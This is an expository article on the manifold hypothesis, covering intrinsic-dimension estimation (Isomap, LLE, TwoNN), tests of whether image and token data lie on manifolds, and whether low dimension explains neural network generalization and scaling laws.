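# The manifold hypothesis as an explanation of why deep learning generalizes

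## What does the manifold hypothesis claim, and does real data fit it?

The manifold hypothesis is the claim that real-world data recorded as very many numbers, such as images, sound or text, lies on or near surfaces where a few numbers are enough to specify each point. It started as a working assumption in data visualization and has since become a standard explanation of why deep learning works. The explanation conflates three claims that need not all be true: that real data is low-dimensional, that low dimension makes it possible to learn from a feasible number of examples, and that this accounts for the success of deep networks in particular. The second and third claims depend on the first, which is hard to check.

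A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns an input such as an image into an output such as a label. It works in layers, each of which uses its weights to combine its input numbers and then applies a simple nonlinear function to the results. A layer's outputs are called its activations. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers. Generalization means performing well on data that training did not use, usually new data from the same distribution.

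Suppose a mug sits on a turntable, with a lamp beside it that moves up and down. A black-and-white photograph of 64 by 64 pixels records 4,096 brightness values, so each photograph is a point in a space whose dimension, called the ambient dimension, D, is 4,096. If only the turntable and the lamp move, two numbers determine the whole picture, so the intrinsic dimension, d, is 2. The photographs form a two-dimensional sheet inside the larger space, most of which consists of images that look like static. The sheet is curved, so averaging two photographs pixel by pixel gives a double exposure rather than the mug at an angle in between. A space like this, which looks flat close up but may curve overall, is called a manifold. Other examples are a line, a circle and the surface of a sphere.

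### Where the idea came from

Two papers in the same issue of *Science* in December 2000 turned this picture into working algorithms. Tenenbaum, de Silva and Langford (2000), in *A Global Geometric Framework for Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction*, presented Isomap and ran it on 698 synthetic images of a face, again with 4,096 pixels each. Two pose angles and one lighting angle accounted for all the variation. Principal component analysis, the classical tool, looks for a flat subspace that preserves as much of the variance as possible, and it missed the three dimensions because the surface bends. Isomap measures distance along the surface instead:

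1. Link each point to its nearest neighbours (six of them, for the faces), since over short distances a straight line is a fair stand-in for a path along the surface.
2. Estimate the distance between faraway points as the shortest route through these links, adding up many short hops.
3. Place the points in a space of few dimensions so that straight-line distances there match the route lengths as closely as possible.

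The mismatch stops shrinking once the new space has enough dimensions, and that number of dimensions is an estimate of d. For the faces, the estimate was three, and the recovered coordinates correlated at 0.90 or better with the true pose and lighting. In *Mapping a manifold of perceptual observations*, Tenenbaum had tried an earlier version of the method on face images.

The companion paper, by Roweis and Saul (2000), *Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction by Locally Linear Embedding*, avoids using distances between far-apart points. Locally linear embedding represents each point as a weighted mix of its neighbours, then looks for low-dimensional coordinates in which the same weights still reconstruct each point. Roweis and Saul applied it to 2,000 photographs of one face and to counts of how often 5,000 words appeared in 31,000 encyclopedia articles. They also argued that structure in the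 world makes inputs such as neighbouring pixels vary together, so observations end up "on or close to a smooth low-dimensional manifold".

Neither paper tested the hypothesis. Algorithms of this kind return a smooth surface whether or not the data has one, and Tenenbaum and colleagues chose their examples for "visually compelling structures". Both papers also suggested that some data might not fit a single manifold. The Isomap team ran their method on a thousand handwritten 2s, which they thought had no clear manifold geometry, and they did not expect the dimension to be the same across the whole set. Roweis and Saul added in a note that data might lie on several manifolds of different dimensions. Lawrence Cayton's 2005 survey *Algorithms for Manifold Learning* collected the methods of this period. Bengio, Courville and Vincent brought the idea into deep learning with their 2013 review *Representation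 Learning*, which later papers usually cite for the hypothesis.

### What a test could establish

A smooth curve can pass through any finite set of points if it winds enough. So the claim that data lies near a low-dimensional manifold rules out no finite dataset unless it also limits how large and how tightly folded the manifold can be.

*Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan, 2013) makes those limits explicit by fixing a dimension d, a maximum volume V and a minimum reach τ. The reach is the largest distance r such that every point less than r from the manifold has a single nearest point on it. A circle's reach is its radius, because the centre is equally far from every point on the circle. Tight bends make the reach small, and so do folds that pass close to one another.

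Given independent random samples, their algorithm outputs one of two statements, which is true with probability at least 1 − δ. The first is that some d-dimensional manifold with volume at most CV and reach at least τ/C lies within mean squared distance Cε of the data. The second is that no d-dimensional manifold with volume at most V/C and reach at least Cτ lies within mean squared distance ε/C of the data. The constant C depends only on d. In borderline cases both statements are true, so either answer is correct.

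The number of samples required grows, up to logarithmic factors, as N/ε², where N = V(τ^(−d) + (ετ)^(−d/2)). The ambient dimension does not appear in this bound, so in principle checking for a low-dimensional manifold is no harder in a million dimensions than in a hundred. However, the intrinsic dimension d is in the exponent, and the computing time is exponential in the number of samples. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, add that the paper never gives values for key constants, so nobody can run the test in practice. The result's value is conceptual. It shows that the hypothesis is testable once someone specifies a dimension, a size and a degree of smoothness, which people who invoke the hypothesis seldom do.

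### Measuring intrinsic dimension

Instead, researchers mostly assume a manifold and estimate its dimension. *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduced a popular tool for this, TwoNN, which uses only the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours.

The reasoning is short. Suppose the data is spread evenly around a point. Given r₂, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in a d-dimensional ball of radius r₂. The volume of a ball grows as the d-th power of its radius, so the chance that the nearest neighbour lies within r₂/μ of the centre is μ^(−d). The share of points whose ratio r₂/r₁ falls below μ is therefore

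F(μ) = 1 − μ^(−d).

The density of the data cancels out, leaving d = −log(1 − F(μ)) / log μ. To estimate d, one computes the ratio μ for every point, sorts the ratios to get F, and plots −log(1 − F) against log μ. The slope of a straight line fitted through the origin is the estimate. Facco and colleagues leave out the largest tenth of the ratios because a few outliers can badly distort the fit. On one heavy-tailed test set of true dimension 20, the estimate was 6 with the outliers and 22 without them.

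The median ratio, where F is one half, is 2^(1/d). For d = 2, the second neighbour is typically 1.41 times as far away as the first. The ratio falls to 1.07 for d = 10, 1.014 for d = 50 and 1.012 for d = 60. The last two values are so close that slightly uneven density in the data can hide the difference between them. Uneven density is also hard to avoid in high dimensions, because even the nearest neighbours are far away and the method needs constant density over that whole distance. The number of points needed to bring neighbours closer grows exponentially with d.

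Estimates of intrinsic dimension are usually too low. Hadfield (2026), in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks*, found this on synthetic data of known dimension and proposed a different measure. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, show that the underestimation is modest in the small test cases used in older papers but grows drastically as the true dimension rises.

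Noise, by contrast, raises the estimate. A flat sheet with a little random jitter in twenty other directions looks two-dimensional at large scales, but with enough data the nearest neighbours are so close that the jitter dominates the distances between them, and the estimate rises. Facco and colleagues deal with this by repeating the estimate on smaller and smaller subsamples and looking for a range where it stays constant. That constant value is 3.5 for the Isomap faces, where the correct answer is 3, and 13.4 for images of handwritten 2s, which have 784 pixels. On this view, intrinsic dimension depends on scale, so an estimate is incomplete without the scale at which it was measured.

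Better calibration requires realistic data with known geometry. Koulakis and Seibold write in *The data manifold under the microscope* that researchers have so far had to choose between mathematical toy surfaces and real datasets whose geometry they can estimate only coarsely. Koulakis and Seibold are building intermediate benchmarks by adding further transformations to two existing image collections.

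### Images: one manifold or several?

A manifold in the strict sense has the same dimension everywhere. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (Brown, Caterini and colleagues, 2022) calls this implausible for images, since describing a handwritten 8 should take more numbers than describing a 1. The paper proposes that image data lies on a union of separate manifolds whose dimensions differ.

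Brown and colleagues tested indirectly whether the classes in a dataset are disconnected. Many image generators turn random noise into pictures through a continuous function, which cannot map a connected region of noise onto disconnected pieces. If the classes are disconnected, a single generator for the whole dataset must produce some images that fall in the gaps between them, and a separate generator for each class should do better. They trained both kinds with the same computing budget and scored them by FID, a standard measure of image quality where lower is better. Using separate generators improved the score from 19.1 to 13.5 on the handwritten digits of MNIST and from 147 to 133 on the photographs of CIFAR-10. Splitting the data at random instead of by class made both scores worse, so the gain did not come from the extra parameters.

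Two datasets fit less well. On CIFAR-100, the separate generators did much worse, which Brown and colleagues attributed to too few images per class. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the random split scored slightly better than the split by class, though with wide error bars.

They estimated the dimension of each class separately, using a close relative of TwoNN. The estimates varied widely between classes in every dataset they tried except SVHN. In CIFAR-100, the classes with higher estimated dimension were also somewhat harder to classify, with a correlation of about −0.25. One of their side experiments also tests the estimator. They generated pictures of golden retrievers from 120 random inputs, so the true dimension was at most 120, and got an estimate of 22. When they set all but one of the inputs to zero, the true dimension was at most 1 and the estimate was 3.

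Even a union of manifolds may be too simple a model. Wang and Wang (2024), in *CW Complex Hypothesis for Image Data*, argue that dimension changes from point to point even within a single connected piece, and they propose "manifolds with skeletons" instead. This could happen when a drawn rectangle shrinks to a line, because its width stops being a separate degree of freedom while the set of images stays connected. These amendments make the hypothesis less elegant, but every version still puts images on sets of much lower dimension than pixel space.

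### Tokens in language models

Text is a harder case because it isn't made of points in a space. A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and then looks up a learned list of numbers for each token, called its embedding. Robinson and colleagues tested whether these embeddings form a manifold in four open models: GPT2, Llemma7B, Mistral7B and Pythia6.9B.

They count how many other tokens lie within distance r of a given token. On a d-dimensional manifold, the count grows as r^d, so a plot of its logarithm against log r is a straight line of slope d. A change of slope that is significant at the 10⁻³ level is evidence against a manifold at that token. They also test for a looser structure, a fiber bundle, which may have more dimensions at close range than at long range, just as a rope looks three-dimensional up close and one-dimensional from far away.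 For a fiber bundle, the slope may fall as r grows but must not rise.

| Model | Tokens | Tokens rejecting a manifold | Median dimension, small radius | Median dimension, larger radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2 | 50,257 | 68 | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma7B | 32,016 | 33 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral7B | 32,016 | 40 | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 108 | 5 |

The paper's title is stronger than this evidence supports. The rejections come to roughly one token in a thousand, which is also the test's significance level, so their number alone would not prove much unless it already allows for testing every token. The smallest p-values are more convincing, at 5 × 10⁻⁹ to 3 × 10⁻⁷ after accounting for multiple testing. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that sharp curvature can also produce a rejection. The fiber bundle is arguably closer to what people mean by data lying "on or near" a manifold,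 since noise adds dimensions only at close range. It is rejected less often, with no rejections in Pythia6.9B, one in Llemma7B and a handful in the other two models.

The spread of local dimensions is harder to explain away. In GPT2, a quarter of tokens have a small-radius dimension of 20 or less and another quarter have 531 or more, out of an ambient 768, so no single d describes them all. This spread may not reflect language itself. Llemma7B and Mistral7B have the same vocabulary, yet their irregularities differ markedly, which suggests that much of the irregularity comes from how each model was trained. Schulte and Rügamer raise the more basic objection that a vocabulary is a finite set of points and therefore has dimension zero. For text, then, "the data manifold" is at best an idealization, and anyone who relies on it has to specify which space contains it.

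### Dimension inside a network

Researchers have also applied TwoNN and similar estimators to each layer's activations. They repeatedly find that the estimated dimension rises through the early layers and falls through the later ones. Some interpret the rise as a stage at which the network forms abstractions.

Schulte and Rügamer prove that the true dimension of data cannot rise as it passes through a layer. Their proof needs only that the layer is Lipschitz, meaning that it stretches distances by at most a fixed factor L, and they show that the usual network components are. The dimension at a point is the number d for which the share of data within radius r shrinks like r^d as r goes to zero. A Lipschitz layer sends everything within r of a point to within Lr of that point's image. The share of data within Lr of the image is therefore at least the share that was within r of the original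 point, so it shrinks no faster as r goes to zero, and d cannot increase. The same holds for unions of manifolds.

Yet the estimates do rise, both in image classifiers and in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. Earlier researchers had acknowledged that their estimates were too low and treated them as lower bounds, hoping that the pattern across layers would still be meaningful. If the estimate rises when the true dimension never does, that pattern is unreliable too. In the three language models, Schulte and Rügamer traced the rise to activations moving apart. The distances to near and slightly farther neighbours grow by similar amounts, so their ratios shrink towards 1, and ratios near 1 produce a high TwoNN estimate. The estimates also track the entropy of the activations' variance, which measures how evenly the activations spread over different directions.

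However, the theorem applies in the limit as the radius shrinks to zero, while every estimate uses finite data at a finite scale. A layer can take a direction in which the data barely varies and stretch it until the estimate detects the variation. The jittered sheet would then appear to have many dimensions instead of two, even though its dimension in the strict sense would be unchanged. So the hump may well reflect a real property of networks, such as how many directions they use, but it is not the dimension of a manifold in the sense the hypothesis requires.

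That is a problem for any argument that takes its value of d from activations, as Sharma and Kaplan's theory of how error falls as models grow does. It matters much less for the claim about data, because dimensions measured on raw pixels, such as those Pope and colleagues published for standard image datasets in 2021, involve no layers. These estimates share the general bias towards low figures, so their exact values deserve little trust. But when images have thousands of pixel values, an estimate in the tens could be much too low and d would still be far below D.

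## Does low-dimensional data explain why neural networks generalize?

Images occupy sets of far lower dimension than pixel space, even if nobody knows exactly how low. The usual argument from this fact to generalization has four premises:

1. Learning a general smooth function of D numbers takes an amount of data that grows exponentially with D.
2. Real inputs have a small intrinsic dimension d.
3. The correct output varies smoothly along the data manifold.
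4. Neural networks exploit the manifold without anyone specifying where it is.

If all four hold, the amount of data a network needs depends on d rather than D, and a feasible number of examples can be enough.

### The curse of dimensionality

The first premise is a theorem of statistics. Suppose a method has to estimate an unknown function from n noisy examples. Let s be the function's smoothness, roughly the number of times one can differentiate it before it becomes rough. For the hardest functions of smoothness s in d dimensions, even the best possible method has a squared error that shrinks no faster than

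n^(−2s/(2s+d)).

The exponent comes from a trade-off between blurring and noise. To predict the output at a point, a method pools the examples within some distance h. Pooling blurs detail, which adds a squared error of about h^(2s). The neighbourhood contains about nh^d examples, so noise adds an error of about 1/(nh^d), which grows as h shrinks. The two errors are equal when h = n^(−1/(2s+d)), and substituting this into h^(2s) gives the rate.

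For s = 2 and a target squared error of 0.1, ignoring constants, the formula requires 10^(1+d/4) examples. That is about 3,200 for d = 10, and about 10^769 for d = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 photograph. *Nonparametric Regression on Low-Dimensional Manifolds using Deep ReLU Networks* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point about ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million labelled photographs of 150,528 values each. Networks learn both datasets well, so these problems must be much easier than the worst case. Low-dimensional inputs would make them easier, but so would a special kind of target function.

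### Theorems about networks on manifolds

Three papers from 2019 prove versions of the fourth premise. All three study ReLU networks, whose nonlinear step replaces negative numbers with zero. *Deep ReLU network approximation of functions on a manifold* (Schmidt-Hieber, 2019) shows that such a network can approximate a function of smoothness s on a d-dimensional manifold to within ε using about ε^(−d/s) nonzero weights, up to a logarithmic factor. For a function on the whole D-dimensional ambient space, D would replace d in the exponent. The proof covers the manifold with overlapping patches, much as an atlas covers the globe with flat maps. Early layers convert an input into d coordinates on its patch, later layers compute the function from those coordinates, and a last step combines the results from the patches.

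Chen and colleagues construct a similar network, with a component that determines which patches an input belongs to. Manifolds with tight bends need more patches and therefore a larger network. Both papers then prove that the network that best fits n examples achieves the classical rate with d in place of D, again up to logarithmic factors.

Nakada and Imaizumi (2019), in *Adaptive Approximation and Generalization of Deep Neural Network with Intrinsic Dimensionality*, extend the result to sets too rough to be manifolds. They use the Minkowski dimension, which measures how fast the number of boxes needed to cover a set grows as the boxes shrink. For example, the Koch curve, a fractal with corners at every scale, has a Minkowski dimension of about 1.26. Nakada and Imaizumi also prove that no method can beat their convergence rate in the worst case.

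The theorems guarantee that a suitable network exists and that the best-fitting network generalizes, but gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps that lower the loss, may not find the best-fitting network. Schmidt-Hieber calls computing the best fit "extremely hard if not infeasible", and Nakada and Imaizumi deliberately leave optimization out of their analysis. The theorems also assume that inputs lie exactly on the low-dimensional set, but real photographs have some noise in every pixel. Finally, the networks in the theorems are small. In Chen and colleagues' result, the number of weights grows more slowly than the number of examples, while practical networks often have far more weights than examples.

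### Is the dimension of real images small enough?

*The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) estimated d for standard image datasets with a method related to TwoNN that uses the k nearest neighbours instead of two. The ranges below cover k = 3 to k = 20. The last column applies the formula above to these estimates, with s = 2 and a target squared error of 0.1.

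| Dataset | Numbers per image | Estimated d | Training images | Examples required by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 7–13 | 60,000 | 560 to 18,000 |
| SVHN | 3,072 | 9–19 | 73,000 | 1,800 to 560,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 11–23 | 50,000 | 5,600 to 5.6 million |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13–26 | 50,000 | 18,000 to 32 million |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26–43 | 1.2 million | 32 million to 560 billion |

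They also estimated 9 to 26 for a collection of celebrity faces and 22 to 37 for MS-COCO, a set of everyday scenes. All these figures are far smaller than the number of pixel values. But the argument needs d to be small in absolute terms, and for ImageNet it isn't small enough at this level of smoothness. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) also notes that the intrinsic dimension of visual data is routinely in the tens or hundreds, and concludes that the manifold hypothesis alone does not fully explain deep learning's efficiency. If the target were smoother, d = 43 could be small enough, since with s = 10 the requirement falls to about 1,400 examples. The argument therefore depends on smoothness at least as much as on dimension, and the smoothness of a real image task is unknown.

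These estimates, like most, may be too low. Pope and colleagues used the same kind of check as Brown and colleagues, on pictures generated by BigGAN, which has 128 random inputs. The dimension of these pictures cannot exceed the number of inputs left free. With 10 free inputs, the estimates for pictures of basenji dogs were close to 10. With 64 they ranged from 20 to 32, depending on k, and with all 128 they were almost the same as with 64. This suggests that the method cannot give estimates much higher than those reported for ImageNet, at least with the 10,000 pictures used in that check.

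*Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (Kiani, Wang and Weber, 2024) used a different method and got much higher estimates, from 66 to 120 dimensions for the individual digit classes of MNIST. It used a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, to find the directions that lead back to the data. At d = 100 and s = 2, the formula would require 10^26 examples for a task that networks learn from 60,000.

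### Does higher dimension make learning harder?

Pope and colleagues also used BigGAN to test the effect of dimension directly. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, to distinguish generated basenjis from generated beagles, with 16, 32, 64 or 128 of BigGAN's inputs free to vary. The network needed more training examples to reach a given test error when more inputs were free. With 128 inputs free, resizing the pictures to between 16 and 256 pixels a side made little difference. This result agrees with the theory, although the extra dimensions created by copying pixels are easy to ignore.

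Results on real images were similar but less consistent. For pairs of classes from MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at equal resolution, networks generally needed more examples when the estimated dimension was higher. However, the order of the datasets sometimes changed when there were few examples, and SVHN and CIFAR-10 were closer together than expected from their dimensions. Adding noise in 256 to 2,560 directions to CIFAR-10 images raised the estimated dimension at k = 3 from 13 to between about 20 and 136, depending on the amount of noise. The networks generally needed more examples as the dimension rose. Adding transformations such as rotation and scaling to images of letters had the same effect.

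These experiments show that dimension and difficulty are correlated, but noise and extra variety can also make two classes harder to separate. Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones varied intrinsic dimension and entanglement independently in *The Effect of Manifold Entanglement and Intrinsic Dimensionality on Learning* (2022). They define entanglement as the number of connected flat pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes.

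The simplest test used two intertwined spirals with extra random dimensions. While the spirals were loosely wound, adding dimensions had no significant effect on the number of training examples needed, but at the tightest winding each extra dimension required about 33 more. Similarly, for eights and nines in SVHN and for cats and dogs in CIFAR-10, extra noise dimensions no longer had a significant effect once the researchers had removed enough images near the boundary.

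Kienitz and colleagues conclude that entanglement matters most, followed by dimension. This ranking is less secure than the interaction between the two, because it depends on how one compares a unit of winding with a single dimension. In their simplest regression, winding accounts for about 170 extra examples and dimension for about 100 over the full ranges tested in the spiral experiment. MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 also rank in the same order by entanglement as by dimension, so we cannot separate the two explanations by comparing these datasets.

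In *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, Konz and Mazurowski (2024) trained six networks on four collections of natural images and seven of radiology images, using 500 to 1,750 training examples. Test loss generally rose with the estimated dimension of the data for both kinds of image, but much more steeply for radiology images. Networks also did much worse on radiology images than on natural images when the dimensions and training set sizes were similar.

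Konz and Mazurowski attribute part of the difference to label sharpness, which is high when very similar images have different labels. A small tumour, for example, changes the correct label of a breast scan but leaves most of the image unchanged. Typical sharpness was about 2.5 times as high in the medical collections. However, their formula makes the loss proportional to sharpness times n^(−1/d), so higher sharpness multiplies the loss by the same factor at every dimension. That could explain why the medical losses are higher, but not why they rise more steeply on their logarithmic scale. Konz and Mazurowski acknowledge that other factors may contribute.

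More recently, *IDEST* (Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot, 2026) measured the dimension of networks' activations instead of the dimension of the data. It compared 33 image models trained by self-supervised methods, which need no human-assigned class labels. For each model, it estimated the dimension of the final activations and measured how accurately a simple linear classifier could label images from them. Models with lower-dimensional activations tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of about −0.8 across four datasets. But all the models saw the same test images, so the dimension of those images cannot account for the differences between models. If anything, the finding suggests that good networks compress their inputs further, but it does not explain why some networks do this better than others.

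### Random labels

In the best-known experiment on generalization, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016, *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*) replaced the true labels of training images with random ones. Standard networks still fit the training labels easily, but on new images they did no better than chance. The images, and therefore their intrinsic dimension, were the same as before, and so were the networks and training procedure.

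This is consistent with the manifold argument, which assumes that similar inputs usually have the same label. Random labels violate that assumption because two nearly identical images can have different labels. Low-dimensional inputs and a capable network are therefore not enough for generalization unless the labels also follow the geometry of the data.

The experiment also rules out one simple account of the fourth premise, in which networks generalize because they can represent only functions that vary gently along the manifold. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that if the networks were effectively limited to simple functions, their training error on the random labels would have been high. The approximation theorems depend on such a limit because they cap the size of the network, so they don't explain why a network large enough to memorize its training set generalizes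 when the labels are real. Explicit regularization, meaning penalties and other measures that discourage complicated fits, doesn't explain this either, since Zhang and colleagues found that it can help but is not necessary for good generalization.

### Older methods also benefit from low dimension

Nearest-neighbour regression predicts an output by averaging the outputs of the k closest training examples. If the data lies on a d-dimensional manifold, the typical distance from a new point on the manifold to these neighbours shrinks as n^(−1/d), where n is the number of training examples. The method therefore benefits from low intrinsic dimension without learning anything about the manifold. Kpotufe proved in 2011 that its error rate depends on d instead of the ambient dimension D, as Chen and colleagues recount. Bickel and Li proved a similar result in 2007 for local linear regression, a kernel-type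 method that fits a flat surface to nearby points and gives closer ones more weight.

*The Physics of Data and Tasks* points out that methods built on classical assumptions often do much worse than deep networks on real tasks. Low-dimensional data helps both kinds of method, so it cannot by itself explain why deep networks do better.

Nakada and Imaizumi reply that networks can exploit low dimension in more cases than older methods can. Their guarantee covers fractal sets, while the guarantees for older methods require data that lie on a manifold or are spread fairly regularly at every scale. In their simulations with five ambient dimensions and up to 300 examples, networks beat nearest neighbours and a kernel method. The guarantees do differ, but it is unclear whether the roughness of real image data helps explain why networks succeed on it.

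Networks may also make better use of smoothness. Kpotufe's result is for functions with s = 1, while the network theorems allow higher values of s. For d = 10, the formula requires a million examples at s = 1 and 3,200 at s = 2. However, this advantage comes from the smoothness of the target function, not from the dimension of the inputs.

Other structure in the target function seems a more promising explanation. Schmidt-Hieber observes that many tasks where deep learning succeeds have a compositional structure, in which simple functions feed into one another, as when an object is recognized from its parts and the parts from edges. Deep networks can represent some functions of this kind with exponentially fewer parameters than shallow networks. Convolutional networks also apply the same weights at every position in an image, so they don't have to learn to recognize an object separately in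 each place. Data can be low-dimensional without giving a network either of these advantages.

### Low-dimensional data can still be hard to learn from

The classical rate is stated in terms of the number of examples, not computing time, and it omits constants that can depend on the size of the manifold. Kiani and colleagues show that both omissions matter. They generate outputs with a target network that has bounded weights, put the inputs on a manifold inside a D-dimensional cube, and ask whether an algorithm can learn the target in time polynomial in D.

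Low-dimensional data can explain generalization if the manifold's dimension d is fixed and a polynomial number of samples is enough to put one close to almost every point on the manifold. The algorithm then only has to copy the output of the nearest sample, because a target network of fixed depth and bounded weights cannot change too quickly between neighbouring points. Spheres and other manifolds with positive curvature bounded away from zero meet this condition.

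Learning can become hard if curvature is limited but volume is not. Kiani and colleagues construct a smooth one-dimensional curve that winds past exponentially many corners of the cube. Its reach may grow with D, but more slowly than √D. On this curve, some networks with a single hidden layer are exponentially hard to learn for any algorithm that works from approximate averages over the data, a class that includes standard models of gradient-based training. Under a cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn them. If the reach grows faster than √D, the volume is at most polynomial in D and learning is feasible.

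Their experiments are consistent with this. Training on 1,000 examples from a ten-dimensional sphere gave low test error at every ambient dimension they tried. Training on inputs from the winding curve failed when the ambient dimension was large, even with fresh examples at every step.

The curve is artificial, and Kiani and colleagues expect real data to fall somewhere between the two cases. But the curve's intrinsic dimension is only 1, so a low d alone cannot guarantee learnability. The argument also requires a limit on volume, as does a meaningful test of the manifold hypothesis.

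### Which function does training select?

A large network can fit the same training data with many different functions. These functions agree on the training examples but can differ between those examples, and even more off the manifold, where no data constrains them. Some generalize, while others only memorize the training data. The manifold argument explains why a function that generalizes is available, but not why training selects it over the others.

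Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, offers a possible explanation based on the geometry of the network's parameters instead of its data. As ε shrinks, the volume of weight settings whose expected loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ is called the learning coefficient. In a regular statistical model with p parameters, every parameter has its own effect on the output, and λ = p/2. In a neural network, many changes to the weights don't change the function. For instance, if a unit's output has no influence on later layers, its incoming weights can take any value. Low-loss settings therefore take up more volume, and λ can be much smaller than p/2.

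Watanabe's results are about Bayesian learning, which averages over weight settings and counts those that fit the data well more heavily. For large n, the region of weight space that dominates this average is the one with the lowest sum of two leading terms, n times the loss and λ log n. Among regions that fit equally well, the one with the smallest λ therefore dominates. In the standard setting, the expected error beyond the best achievable is about λ/n, so a network with millions of weights can generalize like a much smaller model if its λ is small.

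This account is compatible with the manifold hypothesis. The loss depends on the data, so low-dimensional inputs and smooth targets may partly explain why λ is small. But gradient descent follows a single path through the weights instead of averaging over them, and it is still unclear how far it shares the Bayesian bias toward small λ.

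## Does the dimension of the data set how fast models improve with size?

The arguments so far concern whether a network can generalize at all. A more ambitious use of the manifold hypothesis predicts how quickly networks improve as they grow. Their loss typically follows a scaling law,

L(N) = E + A·N^(−α),

where N is the number of parameters, A is a constant and α is the scaling exponent. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the network is, because real data is partly unpredictable. Halving the rest of the loss takes 2^(1/α) times as many parameters. At α = 0.5, a value researchers have found for image classifiers, that is 4 times as many. At α = 0.076, which Kaplan and colleagues reported for language models in 2020, it is about 9,000 times as many.

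Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, propose that the intrinsic dimension d explains this difference, with α ≈ 4/d. By "data manifold" they mean the features that a trained network keeps for its task, so their d can be smaller than the dimension of the raw inputs. The journal version is titled *Scaling Laws from the Data Manifold Dimension* (2022).

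### Cutting up the manifold

The derivation treats a network as a device for dividing the manifold into small cells and fitting a simple function in each:

1. With N parameters, the network can fit about N cells. On a d-dimensional manifold, each cell then has a side of about s = N^(−1/d).
2. A ReLU network computes a function made of flat pieces. Within a cell, a flat piece can match a smooth function's value and slope but not its curvature, so the error is about s².
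3. The squared error is therefore about s⁴, which equals N^(−4/d).

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, gives the same exponent because it also grows as the square of the error when the error is small. A ReLU network can have far more than N flat pieces, but Sharma and Kaplan argue that it can't adjust them all independently, so N still sets the resolution.

Halving the side of every cell divides the loss by 16 but takes 2^d times as many parameters, or 256 times as many for d = 8. When d is large, even a modest gain in resolution takes a much larger model, which would explain why scaling laws hold over so many orders of magnitude.

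The derivation assumes a function that curves in a generic way in all d directions. If the function has a simpler structure that the network can find, the loss can fall faster, so the general prediction is a lower bound, α ≥ 4/d, or equivalently d ≥ 4/α. Suppose the output is the sum of one function of three inputs and another function of six different inputs. The manifold has nine dimensions, but a network can learn the two functions separately, and the harder one has only six inputs.

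### Tests on artificial data and images

The cleanest tests use a randomly initialized "teacher" network to generate the right answers. Sharma and Kaplan let between 2 and 19 of the teacher's inputs vary, then trained "student" networks of many sizes on unlimited fresh examples. They measured α from the students' losses, and d by applying TwoNN to the students' final hidden layer. For both squared error and cross-entropy, 4/α was close to d.

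The agreement was looser with the number of inputs, which is known exactly. Measured d was usually somewhat lower than the number of inputs, either because TwoNN underestimates or because a random teacher depends little on some inputs. Selecting teachers that depended more clearly on all their inputs brought measured d closer to the number of inputs.

Two further experiments test the reasoning behind the formula. When Sharma and Kaplan replaced squared error with the p-th power of the error, α changed as 2p/d, as the argument about flat pieces predicts. They also built teachers by adding functions of three or six separate inputs. The measured d was roughly the sum of the parts' dimensions, but 4/α matched the dimension of the largest part alone. These results are good evidence that the mechanism operates in small networks learning smooth artificial functions.

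Results on real images are harder to interpret. For a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, 4/α matched d well, but even the smallest versions overfitted, which makes α uncertain. The power laws for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN were less clear. Other researchers had found α ≈ 0.5 and d ≈ 8 for stronger CIFAR-10 classifiers, which fit the formula, although the two numbers come from separate studies.

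Pope and colleagues estimated the dimension of the CIFAR-10 images themselves at 13 to 26. Sharma and Kaplan's definition allows for this gap, since a classifier can discard features it doesn't need. But under that definition, d also depends partly on training. Sharma and Kaplan predict that the best architectures will tend to have the smallest d, in which case the exponent reflects both the data's geometry and what a network does with the data.

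### Language models

For language, α = 0.076 implies d ≥ 53. Sharma and Kaplan measured d in the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 117 million parameters, using the last token of each of 10,000 texts. Their estimate was above 90, which they describe as consistent with the bound but far from the equality they had hoped for.

It is also unclear what the estimate of 90 measures. When Sharma and Kaplan used 1,024 tokens from a single passage instead of from different texts, the estimate was about 7, so there may be no single dimension to measure. Estimates from the first attention layer were 50 to 80, close to the predicted 53, but Sharma and Kaplan did not count this as support because that layer doesn't yet contain everything the model uses for its prediction. Schulte and Rügamer have since shown that such estimates can rise from layer to layer even though the true dimension cannot.

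The estimate of the exponent has also changed. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) refitted the losses that Hoffmann and colleagues reported in 2022 for the models behind Chinchilla, and obtained α ≈ 0.347. This implies a dimension of 4/0.347 ≈ 11.5 instead of 53, and halving the reducible loss takes about 7 times as many parameters instead of 9,000. The bound still holds, but if α were exactly 4 divided by the dimension, a dimension of 90 would give α ≈ 0.044, about an eighth of the fitted value.

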